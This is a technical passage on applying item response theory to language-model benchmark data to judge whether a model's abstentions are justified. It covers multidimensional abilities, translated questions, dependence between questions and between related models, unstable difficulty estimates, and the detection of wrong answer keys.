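In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied planning, a narrower skill, and still found two abilities. They gave eleven open-weight models 1,040 problems from ACPBench-Hard, a benchmark of planning tasks, and prompted each model in up to three ways. In some tasks, the model must work out which actions are possible now or what an action would change. In others, it must work out what could ever be reached, or what must happen on the way to a goal.

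They compared two ways of combining abilities. In a compensatory model the abilities add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)))

where d is the item's difficulty. In a non-compensatory model each ability has its own chance of success, and the item requires both:

P = [1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − b₁)))] × [1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₂ − b₂)))]

The choice of formula can change whether a model should answer a question. If a model has abilities of 2.2 and −0.4 and all the difficulties are 0, the first formula gives a P of 0.86 and the second gives 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.36. At an answer threshold of 0.5, declining is over-abstention under the first formula and justified under the second. A chemistry question in Finnish probably fits the second formula, because no amount of chemistry knowledge makes up for not understanding the question.

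| Fit | Parameters | Log loss on held-out answers | Accuracy on held-out answers | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ability | 1,089 | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
| Two, compensatory | 2,178 | 0.353 | 84.7% | 23,033 | 23,462 |
| Two, non-compensatory | 2,178 | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| Four, non-compensatory | 4,356 | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

The non-compensatory fit with two abilities has the lowest AIC and BIC, but its lead under BIC is fragile. BIC minus AIC equals d(ln(m) − 2), where d is now the number of parameters and m is the sample size, and the published figures imply that m was 9. With a sample of ten or more, the fit with one ability would have had the lower BIC. The study had eleven models, each tested in two or three ways. The two-ability fit's gain on held-out answers is better evidence for a second ability, although some of that gain might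 come from the shape of the curve, since a product of two logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve.

Huang and colleagues make a convincing case for two abilities by showing that one can change without the other. Larger models scored higher on the first ability but hardly higher on the second. When the researchers gave a model a complete and correct list of reachable states, its second ability rose by 0.22 to 0.80, while the first showed no clear change. An analyst who assumed a single planning ability would overrate most of the larger models on questions about what can be reached, and would tend to label their abstentions on those questions as excessive.

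### Why a dominant factor doesn't settle the matter

Even when a general factor accounts for most of the differences between models, it can put the boundary difficulty b* in the wrong place for a particular subject. For example, suppose abilities in ten subjects each have a standard deviation of 1 across models and a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, which is at the upper end of what the rankings in Humanity's Last Exam suggested. The first factor then explains 64% of the variance and the other nine explain 4% each, so most analysts would say there is a dominant ability.

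But a model's ability in one subject differs from its average over the ten with a standard deviation of 0.6, so a boundary based on the average is off by more than 0.6 in about a third of cases. If a question has a discrimination of 1.5 and the average ability implies a 0.60 chance of success, the true chance would be 0.79 for a model that is 0.6 stronger in that subject, and 0.38 for one that is 0.6 weaker. An error of 0.6 is twice the standard error of 0.3 used in the earlier calculations. A longer test with the same mix of subjects doesn't reduce it, because the extra questions only make the average more precise.

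The share of variance that general ability explains also depends on which models the researchers include. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 2 in a mixture of tiny and very large models, and subject abilities depart from it with a standard deviation of 0.6. General ability then accounts for 92% of the variance in subject abilities. In a group of similar frontier models, where its standard deviation might be 0.5, it accounts for only 41%. The departures are the same size in both groups, so knowledge boundaries estimated from general ability alone are equally misplaced. The 92% figure mainly reflects the wide range of general ability among the models, and is little help in judging whether one model was right to decline a history question.

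The same reasoning applies within a subject. Model A's knowledge may be better in medieval history than in modern history, and within medieval history it may cover some kings and not others.

### Does a translated question keep its difficulty?

Language can act like another hidden ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested this by giving about a hundred models the same questions in several languages. Item discrimination hardly carried over from one language to another, but difficulty carried over better. Between pairs of languages, the average rank correlation of item difficulties under the Rasch model was 0.50 on the mathematics problems of MGSM and 0.52 on MMLU. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. On MMLU, the average was 0.59 for science and medicine and 0.49 for the other subjects.

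If every question became harder by the same amount in Swahili, each model would get a lower ability estimate in that language, and the items would still behave alike. The study therefore looked for shifts in particular questions. It aligned each language's scale with the English one using the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages, then checked the remaining items for differences. Of those remaining items, 48% on MGSM and 32% on MMLU were significantly harder or easier than in English. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 units of difficulty, respectively. Among the items with a significant shift, the chance of a right answer changed by about 38 percentage points.

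Shifts of this size can change whether a model should answer. Suppose a language model's ability in Swahili is 1 and a question has a difficulty of 0 in English. The Rasch model gives a 0.73 probability of a correct answer, so at a threshold of 0.5 the language model should answer. If the Swahili version is 1.5 units harder, the true probability is 0.38 and the language model should decline. Swahili had the largest share of shifted items on MMLU, at 69%.

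Noise in the estimates makes the average shift look larger than it is. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so stronger models may be less sensitive to translation. The study also gave the same models questions in different languages, so it shows that translation can change a question, but not whether a question favours models trained on more text in a particular language. Testing that would require comparing groups of models.

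### Estimating several abilities

The obvious remedy is multidimensional IRT, which estimates several abilities for each language model. Two would be enough for models A and B, one for chemistry and one for history. *Beyond Scores* uses 35 mathematical abilities. Some are areas of knowledge, such as algebra, and others are skills, such as solving a problem in several steps.

*Beyond Scores* estimates several abilities for each model, so someone has to decide which abilities each question requires. A language model proposes a list of abilities, and experts revise it. A language model then labels every question, and experts check a random 10% of the labels. For each ability a question requires, the method compares the tested model's level with the question's difficulty. A neural network turns these comparisons into the probability of a correct answer. As in ordinary IRT, a higher ability never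 lowers this probability, but the models can now rank in a different order on different questions.

The evidence that the 35 abilities are distinct is weaker than the evidence that they predict answers. For 18 of them, the estimates correlated strongly with accuracy on the relevant questions in at least two of three benchmarks, but this is unsurprising because the estimates came from those same questions. Comparing estimates between benchmarks is more informative. Only 19 abilities had more than ten questions in all three benchmarks, and for 14 of those the models' estimates correlated above 0.5 between every pair of benchmarks. But one general mathematical ability could produce the same pattern, because it would make every estimate agree across benchmarks. A better test would be whether models' algebra estimates in one benchmark correlate more strongly with their algebra estimates in another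 than with their geometry estimates.

Estimating several abilities also takes much more data. The standard error of model A's single ability is 0.32 from all 40 questions. From the 20 history questions alone it is 0.49, which puts A's history ability anywhere between −1.80 and 0.11. The upper end is just above the questions' difficulty of 0, so although A got 14 of the 20 wrong, the analyst can't quite rule out that it should have answered them at a threshold of 0.5. The earlier calculation called for about 20 perfectly matched questions to estimate one ability, so 35 abilities would take about 700 if each question measures only one. Benchmarks rarely divide their questions so evenly among abilities. In *Beyond Scores*, the weak estimates came from abilities with fewer than ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues had too few questions in chemistry (22), physics (26) and engineering (18)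 to interpret separate abilities there.

An analyst can reduce this trade-off by starting from the general ability and moving each subject's estimate away from it only as far as the data justify. If subject abilities typically differ from the general one by 0.6, then an estimate from 20 history questions with a standard error of 0.49 should get a weight of about 0.6. Model A's history ability would move three fifths of the way from 0.41 to −0.85, ending at about −0.35. Its chance of answering a history question correctly would then be 0.41, so declining to answer would be justified at a threshold of 0.5. Even a coarse division seems worthwhile, since estimating a separate ability for each dataset improved Truong and colleagues' predictions of hidden answers.

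Narrower abilities come closer to measuring knowledge of single facts, but each is estimated from fewer answers. If every fact had its own ability, IRT could not estimate whether a model knows a fact it declined to give, because the model's other answers would provide no evidence about it.

Any multidimensional fit should also report how uncertain its probabilities are. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (Huang and Gu, 2026) provides a theory for tables with many empty cells. It gives confidence intervals for each model's factors and for the probability of success in an empty cell, which is what an analyst needs when a model declines a question. However, the theory assumes that every cell is equally likely to be empty, whatever the model and the question, which is not true of abstentions.

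## Analyses of benchmark results: are answers and models independent?

Even if one ability is enough to describe each model, an IRT fit still treats every cell in the response matrix as a separate piece of evidence. A model's answers to two questions aren't separate evidence if both questions depend on the same fact, which violates local independence. The same problem arises between models when one is a fine-tuned copy of another. Examiners seat human candidates apart to stop them copying, but nobody takes an equivalent precaution with language models.

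### Questions that rest on the same fact

The usual check on local independence is Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. For each answer, the analyst subtracts the fitted probability P from the score to get a residual. Q3 is the correlation between two questions' residuals across the test-takers. In this invented example, two questions are about the same organist and a third is about someone else. For simplicity, each model has the same P on all three. Residuals are in brackets.

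| Model | P | Organist's birth year | Organist's birthplace | Another composer's death year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.8 | 0 (−0.8) | 0 (−0.8) | 1 (0.2) |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 (0.4) | 1 (0.4) | 1 (0.4) |
| Third | 0.4 | 0 (−0.4) | 0 (−0.4) | 0 (−0.4) |
| Weakest | 0.2 | 1 (0.8) | 1 (0.8) | 0 (−0.2) |

Q3 is 1 between the two organist questions, perhaps because only the second model and the weakest model had seen the organist's biography. Q3 is 0 between each organist question and the third question.

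Many IRT studies skip this check. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes local independence and leaves Q3 to future work. Li and colleagues computed Q3 for the five benchmarks in ATLAS and found averages between 0.002 and 0.011. On ARC and HellaSwag, about 1% of question pairs had a Q3 above 0.20 after adjustment for the average. TruthfulQA had the most such pairs, at 2.1%, and GSM8K the fewest, at 0.2%. They conclude that local independence holds reasonably well and that the exceptions probably come from shared templates or topics.

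The average correlation between questions' residuals is weak evidence that answers are independent, because it would be close to zero even if many questions were linked. In a Rasch fit, each model's fitted probabilities add up to its number of right answers, so its residuals add up to zero. Positive correlations between some questions therefore force slightly negative ones between others. The 3PL in ATLAS weights the residuals, but the effect is much the same.

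The 1% also doesn't rule out widespread dependence. Each of the 839 ARC questions has 838 possible partners, and 1.1% of 838 is about nine, so every question could belong to a cluster of ten. The same percentage could also come from a single group of 88 linked questions, with no links anywhere else. The published figures don't show which is closer to the truth.

Clusters make the standard error of θ too small, because the fit counts repeated evidence as new. If questions come in clusters of m and their residuals have a correlation of ρ (rho) within a cluster, the variance of the ability estimate grows by roughly the design effect:

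1 + (m − 1)ρ

With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 3.7. A thousand questions then give about as much information as 270 independent ones, and the true standard error is 1.9 times the reported one. In the earlier example, an analyst estimated 40 ± 39 over-abstentions among 1,000 questions. With clusters like these in both tests, the estimate would be about 40 ± 75, which is no evidence of over-abstention. The problem is smaller for short tests. If 89 of the ARC questions were drawn at random, the test would include, on average, only one of the nine other questions in each question's cluster, and the reported standard error would be about 12% too small.

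*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, is an extreme case of dependence between answers. Its questions derive from symbolic rules, with about 45 questions per rule, and a model tends to get all the questions from one rule right or all of them wrong. The correlation within a rule averages 0.90, so the design effect is about 40, and thousands of questions measure accuracy only as precisely as about 130 independent ones would. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for the correlation increases the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Some of that correlation exists because certain rules are hard for every model. IRT would account for this part through difficulty, so the 0.90 overstates how much the answers violate local independence.

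A link that covers hundreds of questions is more naturally called another ability. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, fitted a single factor to the scores of 3,792 models on six benchmarks. The parts of the MMLU and GSM8K scores that the factor did not explain still had a correlation of 0.40, probably because MMLU includes mathematics and science. The corresponding correlation for HellaSwag and TruthfulQA was −0.56.

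Links between a few questions can also help an analyst. Suppose P is 0.27 for both organist questions and their residuals have a correlation of 0.3. A model that got the birthplace right then has a 0.49 chance of knowing the birth year, and one that got it wrong has a 0.19 chance. If the threshold for answering is 0.4, only the first model should answer the birth year question. An analyst using an IRT fit that assumes local independence would assign 0.27 to both models and accept an abstention from either.

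### Links that have nothing to do with knowledge

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested whether questions that models get right or wrong together depend on shared knowledge. The study begins with single models that answered the same questions 30 to 100 times. A model's knowledge doesn't change between these passes, so if it tends to get two questions right on the same passes and wrong on the others, that link must come from the testing procedure.

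Ali looked for links in the eigenvalues of the correlations between questions. If the questions were unrelated, noise would spread the eigenvalues around 1, up to a limit of about

(1 + √γ)²

where γ (gamma) is the number of questions divided by the number of passes. A larger eigenvalue suggests that some questions are linked. These are some of the results on MMLU, with 100 passes each. They include only questions that the model got right on some passes and wrong on others.

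| Model and procedure | Questions | Limit | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, independent answers | 173 | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, independent answers | 43 | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one random seed per pass | 41 | 2.69 | 10.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one set of example questions per pass | 93 | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, one set of example questions per pass | 264 | 6.89 | 11.31 |

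All twelve runs with independently drawn answers stayed below the limit. The links appeared only when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or a set of examples. A seed fixes the random numbers used to pick each word, so with a shared seed, a draw that favours the letter B on one question favours it on the others too. With shared examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers. Giving each answer its own seed and keeping the prompt fixed avoids both problems.

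The test can miss small clusters. In simulations with nine linked questions, it detected the link at most a quarter of the time, even at an underlying correlation of 0.2. Independence among one model's answers also doesn't establish local independence in the IRT sense, because two models of equal ability may still have learned different facts.

Ali therefore also gave 500 MMLU questions to 24 models from ten families and compared the eigenvalues with simulations based on a single ability. The largest eigenvalue reflected overall ability. The second was 49.9, above the 99th percentile of the simulations that allowed for guessing.

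To find out why, Ali moved the options to different letters. The grouping then followed the letter of the correct answer, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, and barely followed the question (−0.06 to 0.16), which suggests that the second eigenvalue did not reflect knowledge. Much of this pattern came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies, inflating its score on questions whose answer was A. Without that model, the second eigenvalue fell to 35.0, which is within the range for a single ability, although a smaller excess remained elsewhere.

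Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four arrangements. A model guessing with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of doing this. The remaining structure was only just significant (p = 0.026 against the 2PL and 0.041 against the Rasch model), and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each closely related group. This is weak support for a single ability on MMLU, because a second ability half as strong as the first, affecting only the science and mathematics questions, went undetected in about four fifths of simulations.

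Answer preferences also appear in a much larger set of models. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* analyses 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions and places both on a map, where models do better on questions close to them. In a navigation task, the 145 questions with the answer "No" and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed two separate groups. When the researchers left the estimated effect of answer preferences out of the ranking, two models whose totals differed by only 14 right answers moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. "Yes" and "No" questions may also differ in content, so this may not all be bias. But in a separate experiment with 18 models, the grouping was stronger when the researchers scored the option letters than when they scored the text of the options, which content alone wouldn't explain.

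A model's preference for certain answer letters is a minor threat to verdicts on abstention, because open questions have no letters and an analyst can rotate the options on multiple-choice tests.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied whether different models make the same mistakes. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

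| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions matched. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated there too.

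Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, and so did models with the same architecture on Hugging Face, where that information was available. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. The regression on the Helm data predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60% of their shared errors, rising to about 74% if both models are one standard deviation above average. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

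This is weaker evidence against independence than it looks because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the measure treats every wrong option as equally attractive. Two unrelated models may agree because one wrong option is more plausible than the others. Accurate models would also agree if the answer key were wrong, since they would choose the same true answer and be marked wrong. Agreement on a particular wrong option also doesn't directly distort an IRT model fitted to right-or-wrong scores, because the response matrix doesn't record which wrong option a model chose.

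Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, show that tempting options are part of the explanation. They build on the nominal response model, in which each option k has its own slope a and baseline attractiveness c:

P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ)

The sum runs over all the options. Suppose the right answer has a slope of 1 and a baseline of 0, a tempting wrong answer has a slope of 0 and a baseline of 0.5, and an absurd one has a slope of −1 and a baseline of −0.5. At an ability of −1, a model that gets the question wrong is equally likely to choose either wrong answer. At an ability of 1, it chooses the tempting one 88% of the time. Two strong models that both get the question wrong would therefore often choose the same wrong answer, even if they had only their ability in common.

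Fei and colleagues fitted an extended version to 189 models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. Knowing which wrong option a model chose increased the information about ability per question by 101%, which would reduce the standard error of θ by about 30%. When they ranked models using only their wrong answers, the order had a correlation of 0.94 with the order from the full data, compared with 0.98 when they used only right-or-wrong scores.

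The gain in predicting single answers was smaller. The method correctly predicted whether a hidden answer was right 84.0% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the best right-or-wrong IRT model. Leaving out the language models' preferences for certain option positions lowered the figure only to 83.8%, which also suggests that these preferences matter little overall. The method needs fixed options and the probability the language model gives to each, so it can't be used on open factual questions.

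### What a hundred related models are worth

Ali's study measures dependence between models more directly, by correlating two models' residuals across questions. The correlation was 0.40 for Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini and 0.27 for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average over all 276 pairs was −0.04.

The design effect works for models as it does for questions. If n models have an average residual correlation of ρ, they carry the information of about

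n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 100 reference models form ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family and none between families. Each family is worth 2.7 models, and all 100 are worth 27. On a question that half of them get right, the standard error of the difficulty is then 0.38 instead of the reported 0.20. The 95% margin is ±0.75, so a P of 0.60 could really be anything from 0.41 to 0.76. If all 100 models belonged to one family, they would be worth about three.

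Similar losses occur when several models judge the same material. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families are worth about two independent ones. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. These figures probably overstate the problem for IRT, because some of the agreement between judges comes from differences in difficulty between cases, which IRT is meant to estimate.

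Asking the same model again is even less useful. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the most consistent model, doubling the ratings from ten to twenty raised the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123. An analyst therefore can't make up for a shortage of reference models by entering each one several times.

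A more serious problem than the wider margin is that b reflects what one family learned. Suppose 80 of the 100 reference models descend from a base model whose training data included the organist's biography, and all 80 give his birth year correctly. The other 20 are unrelated to that base model and to one another, and four of them answer correctly. If all the models have an ability of 0, the Rasch estimate of difficulty from these 84 right answers is −1.66. An unrelated model of the same ability is then assigned a P of 0.84, although only 20% of such models can answer correctly. If it declines to answer, the analyst will call this over-abstention at any threshold below 0.84. If the base model's training data had not included the biography, the estimated difficulty would be very high, and the analyst would approve abstentions by unrelated models that may well be able to answer correctly.

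The residuals may not reveal the problem. If nearly all the reference models share a gap in their training data, the fit raises b until it matches their failures, leaving little in the residuals to correlate. The average of −0.04 in Ali's data is also no evidence that the models are independent, because fitting a difficulty to each question with 24 models would produce an average of about that size anyway.

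Shared ancestry therefore seems the most dangerous of these violations when judging a single abstention. Linked questions mostly widen the margins of error, which an analyst who knows about the links can allow for. An estimate of b that reflects one family's training is wrong by an unknown amount, and adding more models from that family makes it look more precise without correcting the error. Ability estimates and over-abstention rates should be less affected, because questions that look too easy will partly offset those that look too hard. This fits the earlier finding that ATLAS estimated the abilities of Mixtral models almost as well when it was fitted without any Mixtral models.

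One remedy is to choose the reference models more carefully. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* excluded fine-tuned, merged and distilled models, because clusters of similar models could skew the fit, and also excluded models from the same families as those under test. That left 102 models, compared with thousands in ATLAS, but the smaller set may not contain much less information. If the 3,747 models behind the ARC figures carried only as much information as about 135 independent ones, about 1% of question pairs would exceed a Q3 of 0.20 by chance, and the links that Li and colleagues found between questions could be mostly noise.

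## Simulations and audits: how reliable are the difficulty estimates?

A boundary difficulty b* is useful only if the analyst also knows where each declined question lies on the scale, which requires estimating the question's difficulty b. Real benchmark data can't directly show how good that estimate is, because nobody knows a question's true difficulty. Researchers therefore run simulations in which they choose the abilities and difficulties, generate right and wrong answers with an IRT formula, fit a model to those answers, and compare the estimates with the chosen values.

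Item response models can rank systems very accurately under generous conditions. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated four evaluations, covering language models, drugs, self-driving cars and security products. In three of them, at least a third of the cells were empty, and some strong systems faced mainly the harder tests. Rankings from a 2PL fit had average rank correlations of 0.996 or higher with the true ranking, while those from plain averages fell as low as 0.809. But each evaluation had only six to eight items, and Kang simulated between 200 and 1,000 attempts for each filled cell. In the language example, 12 models with 500 attempts each give 6,000 answers per item, compared with 12 in a response matrix with one answer per cell. Kang also generated the data from the 2PL, so the fitted formula was correct by construction.

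### Few models and many questions

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated conditions closer to those of real benchmarks, which have far fewer test-takers and far more items than most exams. They generated response matrices under three common IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. Across 18,000 conditions, they compared four estimation tools used in recent benchmark studies.

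| Tool | How it works |
|---|---|
| Marginal maximum likelihood | Assumes a distribution of abilities, averages over it, and searches for the item parameters that make the answers most probable |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Draws many sets of parameter values, with the more probable sets coming up more often |
| Variational inference | Approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution that a computer can fit quickly |
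| Neural pseudo-Siamese estimator | Trains one network on the identities of the models and another on those of the items |

On large benchmarks, the classical estimators could become infeasible. The scalable ones could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Unreliable estimates are the more dangerous failure for judging abstentions, because the analyst still gets a complete list of difficulties and may not notice that anything is wrong. Zhou and colleagues used the neural estimator in PSN-IRT, with just 12 models.

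Abilities may not follow a normal distribution if, for example, researchers test a group of small open models and a group of frontier models with few in between. A normal distribution would put most of the models in the middle. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021) simulated abilities with two peaks and found that a more flexible distribution improved the estimates of both items and abilities. Assuming the wrong distribution had little effect on individual percentiles, which depend mainly on rank. A leaderboard can therefore remain accurate even when the same error makes comparisons between θ and b unreliable.

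The number of reference models also limits how precisely any tool can estimate difficulty. In a Rasch fit with known abilities, the standard error of a difficulty is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of P(1 − P) over the reference models. If their abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an item of difficulty 0 has a standard error of about 0.64 with 12 models and 0.22 with 100, and reducing it to 0.1 takes nearly 500. With 12 models, an estimated P of 0.60 could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.84, even if the analyst knew the examined model's ability exactly. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations with 100 to 1,000 models, the uncertainty of item parameters also shrank in proportion to 1 over the square root of the number of models.

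*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) is more optimistic about small sets. It estimated difficulties from 12 models, then repeated the fit 12 times, leaving out a different model each time. It called the difficulties stable because the new estimates correlated well with the originals. However, each refit uses 11 of the original 12 models. Even if all 12 had answered every question by tossing a coin, the share of right answers per question among any 11 models would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the share among all 12. Comparing difficulties from two separate groups of six models would be a stronger test, since coin tosses would give a correlation of about zero.

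Results from a larger and more varied set are encouraging. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted item response theory to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, after excluding models whose right and wrong answers were too similar to another's. They hid a random 10% of the answers and predicted them with a log loss of 0.271, compared with 0.339 when each item's average was used as the prediction. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.012 on average. But predicting the overall average for every answer gave a log loss of 0.427, which implies that about 85% of the answers were right. The good result therefore comes mostly from questions that were easy for these models, and is weaker evidence about questions near the limit of the strongest ones.

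### Questions that no reference model gets right

Suppose four reference models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and all of them get a question wrong. The Rasch model gives the following probabilities of seeing four zeros:

| Difficulty of the question | Probability of four zeros |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.996 |

When every model gets a question wrong, the probability of that result keeps rising with the question's difficulty, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of difficulty is infinite. The question is probably hard for these models, but their wrong answers can't be used to estimate how far its difficulty exceeds the strongest model's ability.

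An analyst can get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption about which difficulties are plausible before seeing any answers. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s. The most probable difficulty for a column of zeros is then the value of b at which

ΣP = b / s²

where ΣP is the number of right answers the fit would expect from the reference models. The zeros push the estimate up, and the prior pulls it back towards 0. A narrow prior pulls harder. The table shows what happens when a fifth model, also with an ability of 2, declines the question and the answer threshold is 0.5.

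| Prior standard deviation | Estimated difficulty | P for the fifth model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior | Infinite | 0 | Justified |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.66 | Over-abstention |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.36 | Justified |
| 3 | 3.27 | 0.22 | Justified |

The answers are the same in every row, so the verdict depends entirely on the prior. A difficulty predicted from the question's text could replace the prior's arbitrary mean of 0, but in earlier tests such predictions were typically off by 0.7 to 1.6 units, which is enough to change the verdict too.

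With a hundred reference models, the zeros would affect the difficulty estimate much more. Any of these priors would then put the difficulty above the ability of nearly every reference model. The choice between them would matter mainly for a new model stronger than all the others, which unfortunately describes a new frontier model.

Difficulty is also hard to estimate for questions that only a few models get right. With 100 reference models whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about seven would get a question of difficulty 3 right. The standard error of its difficulty is about 0.41, nearly double that for a question of difficulty 0, and a 2PL model would have to estimate the question's discrimination from the same seven successes. At a difficulty of 5, the expected number of successes is only about one, and about a third of such questions would have none.

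Many researchers remove these columns. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 items on which all their generative models gave the same answer, most of them right answers. They also limited every difficulty to between −2 and 2 to stop the estimates from diverging. This suited their goal of finding errors in answer keys. But in a Rasch fit with the same limits, a model with an ability of 2.5 would have at least a 0.62 chance of answering any given question correctly, so at a threshold of 0.5 all its abstentions would look like mistakes.

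They then inspected by hand the 27 items that every generative model had got wrong. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other five to be matters of taste, so none was a sound question that was simply too hard. These items asked models to choose the best of two or four replies, though, so some models would have guessed correctly if the answer key had been right. When every model fails an open factual question, the cause is much more likely to be real difficulty.

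### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose a benchmark gives the wrong birth year for the Finnish organist. Strong models that answer with the true year get a 0, so the fit assigns the question a high difficulty. If another strong model then declines to answer, its abstention looks wise. Abstaining did help its score in one sense, because the benchmark would have marked the true answer wrong. But the model may have known the year, so the high difficulty estimate is misleading about its knowledge.

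Difficulty alone can't distinguish a wrong key from a hard question. In this invented example, one model out of four gets each question right:

| Model's ability | Hard question with a correct key | Question with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The Rasch model bases a question's difficulty only on how many models are marked correct, so a question with a wrong answer key can get the same difficulty as one with a right key. To detect the wrong key, an analyst has to look at which models were marked correct.

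Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used correlations between questions to find suspect ones. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. They show that if answers are locally independent and the total contains all the information about ability, the Rasch model must hold. The chance of success then rises with ability on every question, so no two questions should have a negative correlation across models. A question that tends to correlate negatively with the others is suspect.

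One audit ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by how suspicious they looked, then had people with relevant knowledge check the top 50 in each, including two medical professionals for the medical questions. On the benchmark with the best result, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Many of the flaws were in the grading rather than the answer key. For one arithmetic question in GSM8K, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a separate check of the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were invalid, and 93% of those had grading problems. An IRT model can give such a question a high difficulty estimate even if every language model solved it. Flawed questions can also change rankings a lot. DeepSeek-R1, for example, rose from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after an earlier revision of the benchmark.

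Land and Bikel test each question more directly. They use the same four-parameter formula as PSN-IRT, where d is the upper limit on the chance of success. As ability increases, the chance rises from c to 1 if d is 1, and falls from c to 0 if d is 0. They first estimate the models' abilities from questions that agree with the overall ranking, then hold those abilities fixed and fit each question once with each value of d. A question is suspect if the falling curve fits better.

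In the example, a falling curve can fit the wrong-key question almost perfectly, with an average log-likelihood close to 0. The rising curve fits best when it is flat at 0.25, which gives an average of (ln 0.25 + 3 ln 0.75) / 4, or −0.56. The difference is 0.56 in favour of a wrong key. For the hard question, it is 0.56 against one.

Among the 200 most suspicious of 19,164 questions, 95% had wrong keys, not counting questions that were matters of taste. Counting those as flaws too, 81% of all 874 flagged questions were flawed, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures imply that the method found about 700 flawed questions and missed roughly 550. A simpler ranking, by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, had a precision of 91.5% in its top 200, so most of the signal comes from strong models disagreeing with the key. Another language model, GPT-5.4, made the assessments,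 although Land and Bikel also reviewed the most suspicious questions themselves.

The precision of the top 100 also fell as fewer models were used, from 98% with all 114 to 97% with 57, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. That may be enough to find wrong keys, but by the earlier calculation it would still leave a standard error of about 0.25 or more on each difficulty estimate.

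Both methods also flag legitimate questions. Truong and colleagues show that a legitimate question can correlate negatively with the others if it measures a different ability. A question about the Finnish organist could look suspect even with a correct answer key, if the models that know the answer are small ones trained on Finnish text.

Land and Bikel's method flagged six of the 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written and validated by experts. They treated all six as false alarms, although they did not check the answer keys themselves. On such questions, weaker models seem to guess roughly at random, while stronger models choose the same tempting wrong answer. A wrong answer key produces the same pattern, so the response matrix can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

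These false alarms cause particular trouble when judging abstentions. If strong models are confidently wrong about a question, a strong model that declines it has avoided its peers' error. Deleting every flagged question discards that evidence. Changing the key to the answer most strong models prefer would be worse, because it would make a good abstention look like a mistake. Land and Bikel recommend using the flags to decide which questions to review, not to relabel them automatically.

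### Using answer probabilities

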